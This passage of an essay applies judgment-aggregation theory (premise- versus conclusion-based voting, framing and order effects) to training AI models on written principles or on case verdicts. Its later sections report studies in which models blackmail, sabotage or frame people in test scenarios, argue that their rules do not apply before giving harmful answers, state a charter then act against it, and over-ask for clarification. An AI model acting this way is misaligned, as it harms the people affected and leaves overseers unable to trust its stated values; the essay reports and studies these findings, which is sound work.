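The philosophers were no less susceptible than the others. A 15-second delay with instructions to reflect didn't reduce the effect, and neither did being familiar with the cases or claiming to have had a stable opinion beforehand. Wording had an even larger effect. In a scenario modelled on Tversky and Kahneman's, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as deaths, but only 32% did when they were described as lives saved.

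The order of the cases may also affect which principles people accept after judging them. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect, which would justify judging Push more harshly than Switch. In an earlier study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked participants about the doctrine after they had judged all the cases (*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, 2012). Schwitzgebel's blog post about the results, *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), reports that 62% of philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. When the researchers also arranged a second pair of cases to favor the same answer, the figures were 70% and 28%. Among ethics specialists with PhDs, they were 62% and 29%.

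This second finding did not replicate. In the 2015 study, 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine when Switch came first and 62% when it came second. The confidence interval excludes a difference as large as the original 16 points. But the later study used somewhat different cases and made half the participants pause to reflect. Only 66 philosophers answered under conditions close to the original ones, too few to determine whether the original finding holds. So the order effect on verdicts about cases is well supported, but the effect on principles is uncertain.

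One reader of the blog post objected that fitting principles to judgments about cases may be how moral theory should work. Schwitzgebel replied that the problem is what drives those judgments, since few philosophers would accept the order of the cases as a reason to believe the doctrine. I find his reply convincing, but it depends on the result that failed to replicate.

### How consistency can spread or correct a framing effect

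Schwitzgebel and Cushman suspect that these order effects arise partly because people want to be consistent. Someone who has just condemned pushing the hiker may feel bound to condemn flipping the switch too. Answers to the questions about deaths and lives saved fit this explanation. Each participant answered one question in each wording, and their second answers moved towards those that the first wording usually produces.

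No experiment has tested whether this also happens when training makes a model's judgments consistent, so the rest of this argument is inference. Suppose the agenda contains the principle that an assistant should not praise bad work, along with verdicts on whether to praise a bad poem, a bad song, a bad painting and so on. Every verdict has to match the principle. The question about the poem is worded in terms of "encouraging" the author, so the model approves of praise with probability 0.9. The other questions are worded neutrally, and the model rejects praise with probability 0.6 on each. It leans neither for nor against the principle itself.

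Without a consistency requirement, the loaded word affects only the verdict on the poem. If the developer instead selects the consistent set of verdicts with the highest product of probabilities, the result depends on how many other cases there are. With five others, approving of praise everywhere scores 0.9 × 0.4⁵, or about 0.0092, and rejecting it everywhere scores 0.1 × 0.6⁵, or about 0.0078. Approval scores higher, so the loaded word reverses the other five verdicts and determines the principle. With six others, the scores are about 0.0037 and 0.0047, so rejection scores higher and the poem verdict changes to match the neutrally worded cases.

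Under List's priority-to-the-past rule, the position of the poem question would matter instead. The approval of praise would extend to every other case if the question came first, but the earlier judgments would override it if the question came last.

Making a model's values consistent can't correct every side effect of training. Valuing creativity neither implies nor contradicts the view that an assistant should help with harmful requests, so a check for contradictions wouldn't detect the drop in safety that Arora and colleagues found.

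Correcting a biased judgment also requires other judgments that don't share the bias. If one person writes all the questions and always says "encourage", the model may approve of praise in every case. Its judgments would then be consistent, so training for consistency would leave the bias in place. A developer can ask about the same case in several wordings to expose any disagreement, but someone still has to decide which wording to trust.

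## Do premises or conclusions give the right verdict more often?

When a group's majority judgments conflict, voting on the premises and voting on the conclusion can lead to opposite verdicts. If one of those verdicts is correct, we can calculate how often each procedure reaches it. Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic answers to complex questions*, found that voting on the premises is more reliable in most conditions, but that voting on the conclusion is more reliable in some, provided it doesn't matter how the group arrives at the right answer.

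### The assumptions

In a shorter version of the paper, *Democracy and Argument*, their example is a university department deciding whether a colleague should get tenure, a permanent post. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- The candidate deserves tenure if and only if two premises are true: the candidate's teaching is good enough, and so is the candidate's research.
- Every judge accepts this rule and votes for tenure exactly when they accept both premises.
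- Each judge is right about each premise with the same probability p, called the judge's competence. It is above 0.5 and doesn't depend on whether the premise is true.
- All errors are independent. A judge who is wrong about the teaching is no more likely to be wrong about the research, and neither is anyone else.
- The number of judges is odd.

Most of these come from Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which concerns a majority vote on a single yes-or-no question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the group grows. With two connected questions, adding judges doesn't always help.

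### Three judges

Suppose there are three judges with competence 0.7. The majority is right about a given premise if all three judges are right or exactly two are:

M = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If both premises are true, premise-based voting gives the right verdict only when the majority is right about both, which has probability M², or about 0.61. If one premise is false, the group wrongly grants tenure only when the majority is right about the true premise and wrong about the false one, so the probability of a right verdict is 1 − M(1 − M), or about 0.83. If both are false, the group grants tenure only when the majority is wrong about both, so the probability of a right verdict is 1 − (1 − M)², or about 0.95.

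Under conclusion-based voting, a single judge votes for tenure with probability a, which is p² = 0.49 if both premises are true, p(1 − p) = 0.21 if one is, and (1 − p)² = 0.09 if neither is. A majority of three judges grants tenure with probability a³ + 3a²(1 − a), which is 0.49, 0.11 and 0.02 in the three cases. The table shows how often each procedure gives the right verdict, for three judges and for eleven.

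| | Premise-based, 3 judges | Conclusion-based, 3 judges | Premise-based, 11 judges | Conclusion-based, 11 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both premises true | 61% | 49% | 85% | 47% |
| One premise true | 83% | 89% | 93% | 99% |
| Neither premise true | 95% | 98% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| Average, if all four states are equally likely | 80.7% | 80.9% | 92.5% | 86.1% |

(There are four states because either premise can be the only true one, so the middle row counts twice in the average.)

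With three judges, the averages are almost equal, and the procedures give different verdicts in only about 7% of cases. The averages also make both procedures look better than they are, because the candidate deserves tenure in only one state out of four, so a department that always refused would be right 75% of the time. If competence falls to 0.6, premise-based voting is right 71% of the time and conclusion-based voting 73%, both worse than always refusing.

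### A lean towards "no"

Conclusion-based voting does well on undeserving candidates because it makes tenure hard to get. A judge must accept both premises to vote yes, so doubting either one is enough for a no. Even a judge who mixes up an undeserving candidate's strengths and weaknesses will vote correctly.

The better procedure therefore depends on how common deserving candidates are. If each premise is true 30% of the time, three judges with competence 0.7 are right 87% of the time when they vote on premises and 89% when they vote on the conclusion. If each premise is true 70% of the time, the figures are 74% and 70%. Bovens and Rabinowicz found more generally that conclusion-based voting does best when there are few judges, competence is low and premises are seldom true.

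Conclusion-based voting leans the other way if one true premise is enough for the verdict. Suppose an assistant should refuse a request if it is dangerous or illegal. A judge needs only one of these reasons to vote for refusal, so conclusion-based voting leans towards refusing. The same rule can be restated as allowing the assistant to help if the request is safe and legal, and the tenure calculation applies unchanged to that version.

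### The cost of each mistake

A department may think a bad permanent appointment is worse than a missed good one. In *The doctrinal paradox*, Alabert and Farré (2018) compare the chance of rejecting a true verdict with the chance of accepting a false one when exactly one premise is true. If the two errors count equally, premise-based voting is better for every odd number of judges from three up and every level of competence between 0.5 and 1. This doesn't contradict the near tie in the averages, because a true verdict has half the weight in their comparison but only a quarter in the average over four states.

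Premise-based voting can lose its advantage when wrongly accepting a verdict is much worse than wrongly rejecting it. With three judges of competence p, this happens when a wrong acceptance counts more than p/(1 − p) times as much as a wrong rejection, or about 2.3 times at competence 0.7. With eleven judges at the same competence, the threshold is about 6.6 times. Some decisions may exceed even that, such as whether an assistant should report a user to the police.

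Alabert and Farré's answer to the doctrinal paradox depends on chosen weights and an estimated competence, so their claim to have "a complete solution" is too strong.

### Adding more judges

As the number of judges grows, premise-based voting approaches certainty in all four states, because the jury theorem applies to each premise separately. Conclusion-based voting approaches certainty when the verdict is false. When it is true, the result depends on whether a typical judge accepts both premises, and so on whether p² is above one half. The threshold is therefore

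p = √0.5 ≈ 0.707

Below this level of competence, most judges in a large group will reject a true conclusion, even though most of them are right about each premise. With competence 0.7, three judges voting on the conclusion recognise a deserving candidate 49% of the time, 101 judges 42% of the time, and 1,001 judges only 26% of the time. As the group grows, the overall success rate falls towards the 75% the department would get by always refusing.

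*Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List, 2002) proves these limits and extends them to more premises. If a verdict requires k premises, the threshold is the k-th root of one half, which is 0.79 for three premises, 0.87 for five and 0.93 for ten. Few people are likely to judge ten moral considerations that well.

The median rule, which chooses the consistent set of judgments closest to everyone's, falls between the two procedures. When the verdict is true and the group is large, a fraction p of the judges accept each premise and p² accept the verdict. The true set is then closest if p + p² is above 1, which requires a competence above about 0.618. Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger (2009) show in *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation* that giving the verdict more weight raises this threshold, from 0.5 with no weight toward 0.707 as the weight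 grows without limit.

It is less clear how often real groups face a conflict between the procedures. List shows that the answer depends heavily on the assumed distribution of views. If judges are equally likely to hold each of the four possible views, the chance of a conflict tends to 25% as the group grows. If 26% accept both premises and 24% reject both, it tends to 100%, although it is still only 54% with 1,001 judges. List also cites a study of a 1990 referendum in California, in which fewer than 6% of sampled voters supported the winning combination of results on three environmental proposals. This shows that majorities on separate questions can produce a package that few voters support, though it wasn't a direct case of the paradox because nobody voted on a conclusion that depended on all three.

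### Right for the right reasons

Suppose the candidate is a good researcher and a bad teacher, but the department decides the reverse. It correctly refuses tenure, but for the wrong reasons. Bovens and Rabinowicz treat this as a separate kind of success, which greatly changes the comparison between premises and conclusions.

Premise-based voting is right for the right reasons when the majority is right about both premises. With three judges and competence 0.7, this has a probability of 61% in every state. For conclusion-based voting, Bovens and Rabinowicz require a majority of judges who are each right about both premises, which has a probability of 49%. Cases where mistakes happen not to change the verdict therefore make up about 19 points of premise-based voting's 80.7% average for right verdicts, and about 32 points of conclusion-based voting's 80.9%.

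Premise-based voting can never do worse than conclusion-based voting by this standard. If more than half the judges are right about both premises, then more than half are right about each one. The reverse doesn't hold, because the majority that is right about teaching may not be the same people as the majority that is right about research.

Hartmann and Sprenger (2011), in *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*, object that this comparison is unfair because Bovens and Rabinowicz count the result as a failure whenever no complete view has majority support. A department could instead adopt the most popular view and break ties in favor of one judge chosen in advance. With three judges of competence 0.7, that raises the chance of getting everything right from 49% to 57%. Most of the 13-point gap therefore came from counting ties as failures, but premise-based voting is still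 about five points ahead.

Hartmann and Sprenger also prove that if competence is above 0.5, no unbiased procedure is more likely than premise-based voting to get both premises and the verdict right. A procedure is unbiased here if reversing everyone's judgment on a premise always reverses the group's judgment on that premise and leaves its judgments on the other premises unchanged.

An unbiased procedure has the same chance of success in every state, so the proof can assume that all states are equally likely. Each judge is more often right than wrong, so given the votes, a state is more probable the more of them it agrees with. The state that agrees with the most votes matches the majority on every premise, and premise-based voting always chooses that state.

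Whether the reasons matter depends on what happens next. In Hartmann and Sprenger's example, a city decides against a new harbor because it expects no economic benefit. It later learns that the harbor would have been profitable but would have harmed a marine reserve. The decision was right, and the mistaken reason had no bad effect. But a job applicant who receives a false reason for a justified rejection may be able to contest it. Bad reasons can also damage decision-makers' reputations, even when their decisions are correct.

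### Errors that go together

Judges who share sources of information are likely to share mistakes. Suppose that in half of all cases, eleven judges follow the same opinion leader, who has competence 0.7, and in the other half they judge independently. When they follow the leader, both procedures are right 74.5% of the time, as a single judge would be. Overall, the accuracy of premise-based voting falls from 92.5% to 83.5%, and the accuracy of conclusion-based voting falls from 86.1% to 80.3%. The shared errors halve the difference between the procedures without favoring either one. Annotators who follow the same guidelines probably have correlated errors, and repeated samples from one language model almost certainly do.

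Correlation between one judge's two answers, by contrast, helps conclusion-based voting when the verdict is true. List points out that if each judge is either right about both premises or wrong about both, the procedures always agree. Much less correlation can be enough to make a very large group accept a true verdict that it would otherwise be predicted to reject. With competence 0.7 and independent errors, a judge is right about both premises 49% of the time. A correlation of 0.05 raises this to 50%, and anything higher reverses the prediction. At competence 0.6, the correlation has to exceed about 0.58.

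Differences between judges have the same effect. If half the judges have competence 0.9 and half have 0.5, the average is still 0.7, but on average 53% of them get both premises right. A large enough group voting on the conclusion will then recognise a deserving candidate. The 0.707 threshold is therefore a poor guide for real groups whose average competence is close to it.

### When the verdict is easier to judge

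The calculation assumes that judges work out the verdict from the premises. Hartmann and colleagues defend this for matters like the harbor, where the premises are simple factual questions and the verdict combines them. Moral judgment may often go from the verdict to the premises instead. Many people can tell that a joke is cruel without being able to say whether it humiliates its target or exploits a difference in power.

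Suppose three judges recognise the right verdict directly 80% of the time, whether it is yes or no, but are right about each premise only 70% of the time. Voting on the verdict then gives the right verdict 90% of the time, compared with 81% for voting on the premises. The two methods would do equally well if the judges recognised the right verdict directly only about 72% of the time.

Voting on the conclusion can also be more accurate when many judges make the same mistake about one premise. Suppose the candidate is a good researcher but a bad teacher. In a large group of judges, 70% correctly think the research is good, and 55% wrongly think the teaching is good. Both premises win a majority, so a vote on the premises wrongly grants tenure. If the two judgments are independent, only about 39% of judges accept both premises, so a vote on the conclusion correctly refuses it.

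On the other hand, a vote on the verdict doesn't show how the judges reached it. Bovens and Rabinowicz raise the possibility that some look only at research. If three judges with competence 0.7 all did that, conclusion-based voting would be right 64% of the time, averaged over the four states. Premise-based voting would still be right 81% of the time, as long as the judges answered the question about teaching honestly.

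### When the linking rule is wrong

So far, both procedures have used the correct rule for deriving the verdict from the premises. Suppose a developer's rule is that an assistant should refuse a request if and only if the answer could help someone cause serious harm and is hard to find elsewhere. This rule could fail when the information is all public but scattered, and the assistant would be turning it into a usable plan.

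Suppose the rule gives the wrong verdict in 10% of cases, spread evenly over the four states. Eleven annotators with competence 0.7 vote on the premises, and the developer applies the rule. In the other 90% of cases, this gives the right verdict 92.5% of the time. In the 10% where the rule fails, it gives the right verdict only when the annotators' mistakes happen to cancel the rule's, which is 7.5% of the time. The total is

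0.9 × 0.925 + 0.1 × 0.075 = 0.84

If the annotators can instead recognise the right verdict directly with probability 0.7, a majority of them is right 92% of the time, whether or not the rule is correct. Premise-based voting can't match this even with more annotators, because it can never do better than 90% in the long run. But conclusion-based voting protects against a faulty rule only if the annotators don't use that rule to reach their own verdicts. If they do, it is right only 79% of the time.

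Premise-based voting also makes a bad rule harder to notice. Porello (2017) points out in *Logics for Modelling Collective Attitudes* that the group itself draws the conclusion, and that only a minority of its members may have drawn it on their own. In the earlier example about alerting someone, no member had drawn it.

### What counts as a premise?

The verdict can depend on how the question is divided into premises, and people may disagree about how to divide it. Suppose a good teacher is someone who either lectures well or supervises students well. One judge thinks the candidate only lectures well, another thinks the candidate only supervises well, and a third thinks the candidate does neither well. Two of the three judges then believe the candidate is a good teacher, but two of the three also reject each reason for believing it. If the same thing happens with research, the candidate gets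 tenure when the judges vote on teaching and research, but not when they vote on the four narrower questions.

Bovens and Rabinowicz call premise-based voting unstable for this reason but leave open how serious the problem is. Conclusion-based voting avoids the problem as long as the division doesn't change how each judge reasons.

There is a case for dividing the questions further if the judges are equally competent on the narrower questions and their errors are independent. With competence 0.7, a judge wrongly accepts at least one of two false reasons 51% of the time. A large group would therefore call a bad teacher good if it voted on teaching as a whole, but would correctly reject both reasons if it voted on them separately. This argument fails once the questions are so narrow or technical that the judges do no better than guessing. Two developers could reasonably stop dividing at different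 points and get different verdicts from the same annotators.

### What "right" means for values

All these figures depend on there being a right verdict. Estlund notes in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that some people doubt whether political questions have correct answers, and many people have the same doubt about moral questions. On one view, the right decision is whatever a legitimate procedure produces, so it makes no sense to ask which of two legitimate procedures is right more often.

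Bovens and Rabinowicz reply that people who lose a vote often accept the result as legitimate but still think it was the wrong decision for the group. These voters may be judging the decision by the group's goals rather than their own interests. A decision can be right or wrong by those goals even if there is no moral truth beyond them.

A developer can count a verdict as right if the intended values support it, and define p as the probability that an annotator's judgment about a premise matches the intended one. The equations stay the same, and a right verdict for the right reasons is one the group reaches through the judgments the developer intended. The developer can then use the equations without settling whether moral truths exist, but the calculation can't show that the intended values are good.

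The developer can also estimate some of the numbers. Alabert and Farré suggest using past data, such as how often higher courts overturn a judge's decisions. A developer could carefully judge a sample of cases and compare its judgments with the annotators' answers on each premise and on the verdict. It could use the same sample to check whether the annotators' errors are correlated and how often the linking rule gives the intended verdict.

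The assumption that p is above 0.5 is less safe here than it is for factual questions, because annotators may sincerely hold different values from the developer's. If each annotator matches the intended judgment on some premise only 40% of the time, a majority of three matches it 35% of the time and a majority of eleven only 25%. If the developer has no settled view about a case, there is no intended verdict for either procedure to reach.

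## Should a model be trained on principles or on verdicts?

A developer can write a description of how a model should behave and derive training examples from it. This resembles the premise-based procedure, which settles the principles first. Or the developer can collect judgments about particular responses and let the model learn what they have in common. This resembles the conclusion-based procedure, which settles verdicts and leaves the reasons open. Real training usually mixes the two, so the success rates calculated for voting groups don't directly apply to it.

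### Training on a document

Anthropic introduced the best-known method, Constitutional AI, in 2022. As He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, describe it, people write a list of principles and models do most of the remaining work:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers potentially harmful requests.
2. A copy of the model criticizes each answer in light of one principle, drawn at random, and the original model revises the answer. This repeats several times with new draws.
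3. The developer trains a new model on the revised answers.
4. The new model writes pairs of answers, a judge model picks the one that better follows a randomly drawn principle, and further training makes answers like it more likely.

OpenAI's deliberative alignment (2024) trains a model to reason about a written specification before it answers.

Anthropic's current document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), describes the values and behavior it intends its model Claude to have. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Teaching Claude Why* how the constitution becomes training data. For one dataset, they split the constitution into sections and had Claude write scenarios in which a user asks for advice about a dilemma. Claude then drafted a reply to each and rewrote it to fit the relevant section. Other training text consists of synthetic documents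 about the constitution and stories about AIs that act well. OpenAI's counterpart is its Model Spec, whose principles include "assume best intentions" and "don't have an agenda".

### Training on verdicts about cases

Training on verdicts most often uses preference data, in which annotators pick the better of two responses without having to say why. Developers can also reward whole responses to realistic situations. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026) and reported improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including in domains the training didn't cover.

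Collections of cases are a less developed alternative. Caputo (2024), in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, mentions one project in which experts modify a set of starting cases, and proposes another method that starts from a principle. After someone votes for a principle such as fairness, a language model would generate situations where the principle might apply, and the voter would mark the applications that match what they had in mind. Caputo notes that the model may produce mostly typical situations, although people most need to know what the principle means in unusual ones.

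### Where the comparison is loose

Unlike the law in the court example, a constitution rarely states exactly how a verdict follows from its premises. Suppose one of two replies is kinder and the other is more honest, and the constitution has a principle for each quality. In the last step of Constitutional AI, the judge model prefers the kinder reply when it draws the kindness principle and the more honest one when it draws the honesty principle. The training data then contains both verdicts, and the procedure doesn't determine which principle should prevail.

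*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) supplies the missing rule. It turns a constitution into a list of separately scored items and adds up the scores with adjustable weights. But it estimates the initial weights from an AI's constitution-guided feedback. If that feedback consists of overall judgments about responses, verdicts determine how much each principle counts.

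Documents that state principles also contain verdicts. The Model Spec, for instance, includes an example in which the assistant should write a business plan for a tobacco company without raising moral objections. Verdicts are also often generated from such documents. Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained Gemini 3 Flash on example conversations in which the replies were written by a model with a list of desired traits in its prompt.

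A court that votes on the conclusion can stop once it has a verdict, but a language model has to answer new questions, so it will generalize from its examples whether or not anyone has chosen a principle. The Gemini team wanted to teach its model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Each example was reasonable by itself, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?"

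Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project, which He and colleagues describe, comes closest to a real premise-based vote. About 1,000 US adults cast more than 38,000 votes on statements about how an AI should behave, and the statements with enough support across opinion groups became a constitution. People voted on each statement separately, so the constitution could in principle imply verdicts that few of them would accept, as in the earlier example about alerting someone to danger.

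### When the principles conflict

Two principles can be consistent with each other and still conflict in a particular case. Suppose an assistant should help whenever a request has a plausible legitimate purpose, and should never provide information that could cause serious harm. A researcher then asks for information that is useful in the laboratory but dangerous elsewhere. The two principles and the facts of the request are inconsistent together, although any two of the three are consistent. A developer who checked only the written principles for contradictions would miss this one.

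In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for such cases by generating more than 300,000 requests that each set two values against each other. They gave the requests to 12 models from four companies and scored how strongly each reply favored each value. The models differed substantially in more than 70,000 cases.

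Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. Three judge models read the document and voted on whether each reply complied. A majority of the judges found a problem with all five replies for 1.1% of 1,000 randomly chosen generated requests, and for 9.7% of the requests on which the five models disagreed most. The researchers read these cases by hand and found contradictions like the one above, in which helping violated a safety restriction and refusing violated "assume best intentions".

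If five different replies all break the rules, it may be that no reply could satisfy them, or that the five models, which came from one company, shared a fault. The rate also depends heavily on how the judges' opinions are combined, rising from 9.7% to 49.4% if one objection is enough to count as a violation. Neither figure measures how often conflicts arise in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the requests to create them.

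Mahajan and colleagues point out that annotators and training algorithms have considerable discretion when a document supports both verdicts. Developers could limit that discretion by ranking the principles, as US law ranks federal law above state law. But somebody would have to defend the ranking, as with List's ordering by importance.

### One rule, several readings

Some disagreement arises because judges interpret the same principle differently. In one of Zhang and colleagues' cases, a user asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model provided one. OpenAI's o3 judged that the reply complied with the Model Spec because it contained no false statements. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out well-established science violated the requirement of factual accuracy. Overall, each pair of judges agreed on roughly 70% of replies. Their Fleiss' kappa,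 which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42.

He and colleagues rewrote 56 principles from an earlier Claude constitution as simple requirements and asked five open-weight models whether real conversations complied with each. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.

That sounds worse than it is, because five judges who each departed from a shared reading only 13% of the time, independently, would fail to be unanimous in about half of all cases. But two of the rules split the judges more than 85% of the time, which would require each judge to depart about 32% of the time. One of these rules requires a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". It's hard to say whether, for example, a reply about a spreadsheet formula does that, so some of the disagreement is probably about whether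 the rule applies at all.

Courts reduce such disagreement with shared methods of interpretation, and He and colleagues tried the same with models. For the five most disputed rules, they told every model judge to use one of 12 methods adapted from legal practice, such as reading the rule narrowly or according to its purpose. For all five rules, the judges disagreed the most, or nearly the most, when they were given no method. However, judges who all read a rule narrowly can agree and still miss what its writers meant.

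Training on verdicts avoids arguments about how to word a principle, but annotators still have to interpret something, even if it is only the word "better".

### Carrying principles over to new cases

Advocates of training on principles mainly argue that it generalizes. No developer can collect a verdict on every situation, but a model that has learned the reason for a verdict should be able to apply that reason elsewhere. The earlier comparison supports this, since training on responses that included ethical deliberation cut misconduct much more than training on the same conduct without it.

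Kutasov and colleagues also tested the idea with training data much less like the test. Their test scenarios gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime, whereas in the advice dataset the user faces the dilemma. Training on this dataset reduced misconduct from 22% to about 1%. It worked as well as training on a dataset 28 times larger that closely resembled the test, and it led to better results on a broader assessment of the model's behavior. Most of the benefit depended on rewriting the replies to fit the constitution. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

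The rewriting could have improved the replies in other ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of principles. Another experiment comes closer to isolating it, because it used no examples of the model facing the test's dilemmas. The researchers trained a base model on constitution documents and fictional stories, then on ordinary chat data, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. They concluded that combining principles with demonstrations works best.

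The Gemini team's results favored demonstrations slightly more. Example conversations improved behavior on all four of the team's safety tests, which differed from the training data in format or subject. Documents about the desired traits helped on most of the tests, and the benefits of the two methods were often additive. After early versions of document training, the model could name the traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation.

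Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, separated the two kinds of training more carefully. They invented a world in which an AI assigns ships' crews to trading runs under a charter, with rules such as preferring qualified crews that have had fewer runs that year. They trained models on documents about the whole charter, then on decisions illustrating five of its seven clauses. The models learned those five clauses fully, but so did models trained only on the decisions.

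The documents improved compliance with the two clauses that the decisions didn't illustrate. GLM-4.5-Air complied with those clauses 53% of the time when it had been trained on the documents, compared with 19% when it hadn't. For a smaller Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of those clauses with general descriptions. Principles did carry over to new cases, but not reliably, and partly because the documents included worked examples.

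Principles can also work without further training. *Reflect* (2026) puts a constitution in the prompt and has the model assess, criticize and revise its own answer. The model followed the principles better this way than with a few example answers in the prompt, although the extra round of revision may account for some of the advantage. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to reason this way with a randomly chosen constitution for each prompt, so that it learns to apply principles in general rather than one fixed set.

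### When verdicts contradict the document

Baines and colleagues also tested what happens when the training decisions conflict with the documents. At first, all 8,192 decisions fitted both the charter and a simple policy of hiring the cheapest crew, so only the documents indicated which one to follow. In new cases where the two policies differed, a GLM model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time. The researchers then replaced 164 of the decisions, or 2%, with ones that favored the cheapest crew over the charter's choice. After this change, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

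The 2% figure makes the documents' influence look weaker than it was, because the other 98% of the decisions gave no information about which policy to follow. All the informative decisions therefore pointed toward price. In a more balanced mix, with 10% of decisions supporting each policy, the documents' influence still weakened. Most developers should expect at least a few of their rated examples to contradict their constitution, so this weakening is a serious problem for a method meant to fill gaps in those examples.

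Asking the model about its principles would not have revealed the change. In ordinary conversation, the version that usually hired the cheapest crew endorsed the charter about as often as the version that followed the charter.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found a similar pattern when later reinforcement learning rewarded a model for breaking its rules. Prior training on a constitution slowed the change in one setting, but didn't prevent it in either of the two they tried. The model often argued that its rules didn't apply, rather than abandoning them. In one setting, such arguments preceded 92% of the harmful answers from models trained on a constitution, compared with 34% of those from the original model. Some effects of the earlier training persisted in tasks unlike those the later training rewarded.

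The researchers also compared three constitutions with the same rules. One gave no reasons, one said the rules were binding because the constitution assigned them, and one derived the other rules from America's interests. The reasons made little difference. This is evidence against the idea that explaining a rule protects it. But American interests are an odd reason to be honest, and a better reason might have had more effect. The researchers also trained only one model on each constitution.

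The effects of document training seem to last longer when later training has the same aim. The benefits that Kutasov and colleagues measured persisted through reinforcement learning that targeted harmlessness. For OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), researchers trained a model on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, and then on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training. The model did no better on realistic tests of AI agents than one trained without the documents. Those documents were stories and articles rather than a specification, so the two results don't directly conflict.

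Training on verdicts can also have lasting effects. Jagadeesh and colleagues report that their model's gains persisted under adversarial pressure, and Khursheed and colleagues note that it resisted harmful fine-tuning better than a comparison model that used the same amount of computing power. But the rewards targeted traits the researchers had chosen beforehand, so a kind of principle still guided the verdicts.

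### Endorsing a value and advising against it

The other main argument for principles is that people can inspect them. A developer can read a constitution, and a user can read the model's reasons. Inspection is less useful if the stated reasons don't determine what the model does.

Rakshit and Zhang asked models which of ten basic values, such as security and benevolence, they would encourage when advising a particular person. The models then wrote the advice, either immediately or after four steps of explicit reasoning. The table shows how well the values in the advice matched the values the models had endorsed. A perfect match scores 1, and random answers score about 0.3.

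| Model | Immediate advice | Advice after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.48 | 0.50 |

Reasoning worsened the match in three of the four models and slightly improved it in Gemini-3-Flash, the newest. Values such as achievement often appeared in GPT-4o's reasoning but not in its advice.

Some mismatches occur because the score treats a value that the advice doesn't mention as if the model were neutral about it. If a model endorses six values and then writes a short, sensible reply that touches on two, it loses credit for the other four. The low scores therefore show that endorsements are a poor guide to advice, but not how often the advice contradicts them.

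Rakshit and Zhang also tried to close the gap. Correcting the final advice worked better than correcting the reasoning that led to it, which suggests that developers should check verdicts even when the principles look right. However, the comparison is somewhat biased toward correcting the advice, because the correcting system identified values with the same kind of automated judge that produced the scores.

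Baines and colleagues saw something similar in their trading world. After reinforcement learning, a model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning and then still chose the cheapest crew.

### Agreeing on verdicts without agreeing on reasons

Arguments for starting from verdicts come mostly from law. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that people who disagree about morality can often agree about a particular case, which he calls an "incompletely theorized agreement". As Caputo explains in the 2024 paper, Sunstein thinks judges should reason by analogy from settled cases, because announcing a general principle can exclude people who accept the verdict for other reasons.

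Judgment aggregation gives this argument some support. Suppose three annotators all think that an assistant should add a warning to its advice about a table saw. One wants to prevent injuries, one thinks beginners may not know the risk, and one worries about lawsuits. Each thinks their own reason is sufficient and rejects the other two. They would vote unanimously for the warning but reject each reason by two to one. A developer who derived the verdict from the votes on reasons would therefore leave out a warning that all three annotators wanted.

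But the annotators may not agree on the next case. Suppose a user asks about a glue that can't hurt anyone but will ruin the finish on a table. Only the annotator who worries about what beginners know would want a warning. The verdict about the saw fits all three reasons, so the model can't learn from it which one to follow. Agreement without theory works for a court partly because judges will be there to decide the next case, but a deployed model has to decide it without the annotators.

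Written rules need cases too. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it's unclear whether it covers bicycles, strollers or an ambulance. Hart argued that words have a settled core of meaning and uncertain edges. In Caputo's account, a series of decisions gradually settles what the rule means at those edges.

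However, reasoning from past cases brings back path dependence. Suppose annotators consider one case at a time and treat similar cases alike. If they start with a beginner's bad poem, they may allow praise and then, by analogy, allow it for a beginner's bad business plan. If they start with the business plan, they may forbid praise because someone could lose their savings, and then forbid it for the poem too. Courts face the same problem when they follow precedent, which is List's example of the priority-to-the-past rule. Courts can occasionally overrule an old decision, and a case collection would also need a way to overrule past verdicts.

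### Adjusting both together

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) argues that training should make more use of the interplay between rules and cases. In its simplified account, a judge starts with the written rules and looks for a pattern in earlier decisions. If several patterns fit equally well, the judge chooses between them by appealing to values such as justice, as the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin recommended. The new decision and its reasons then guide later decisions. A developer following this approach would presumably use the constitution to settle cases that the examples leave open, and revise the constitution when its verdicts look wrong.

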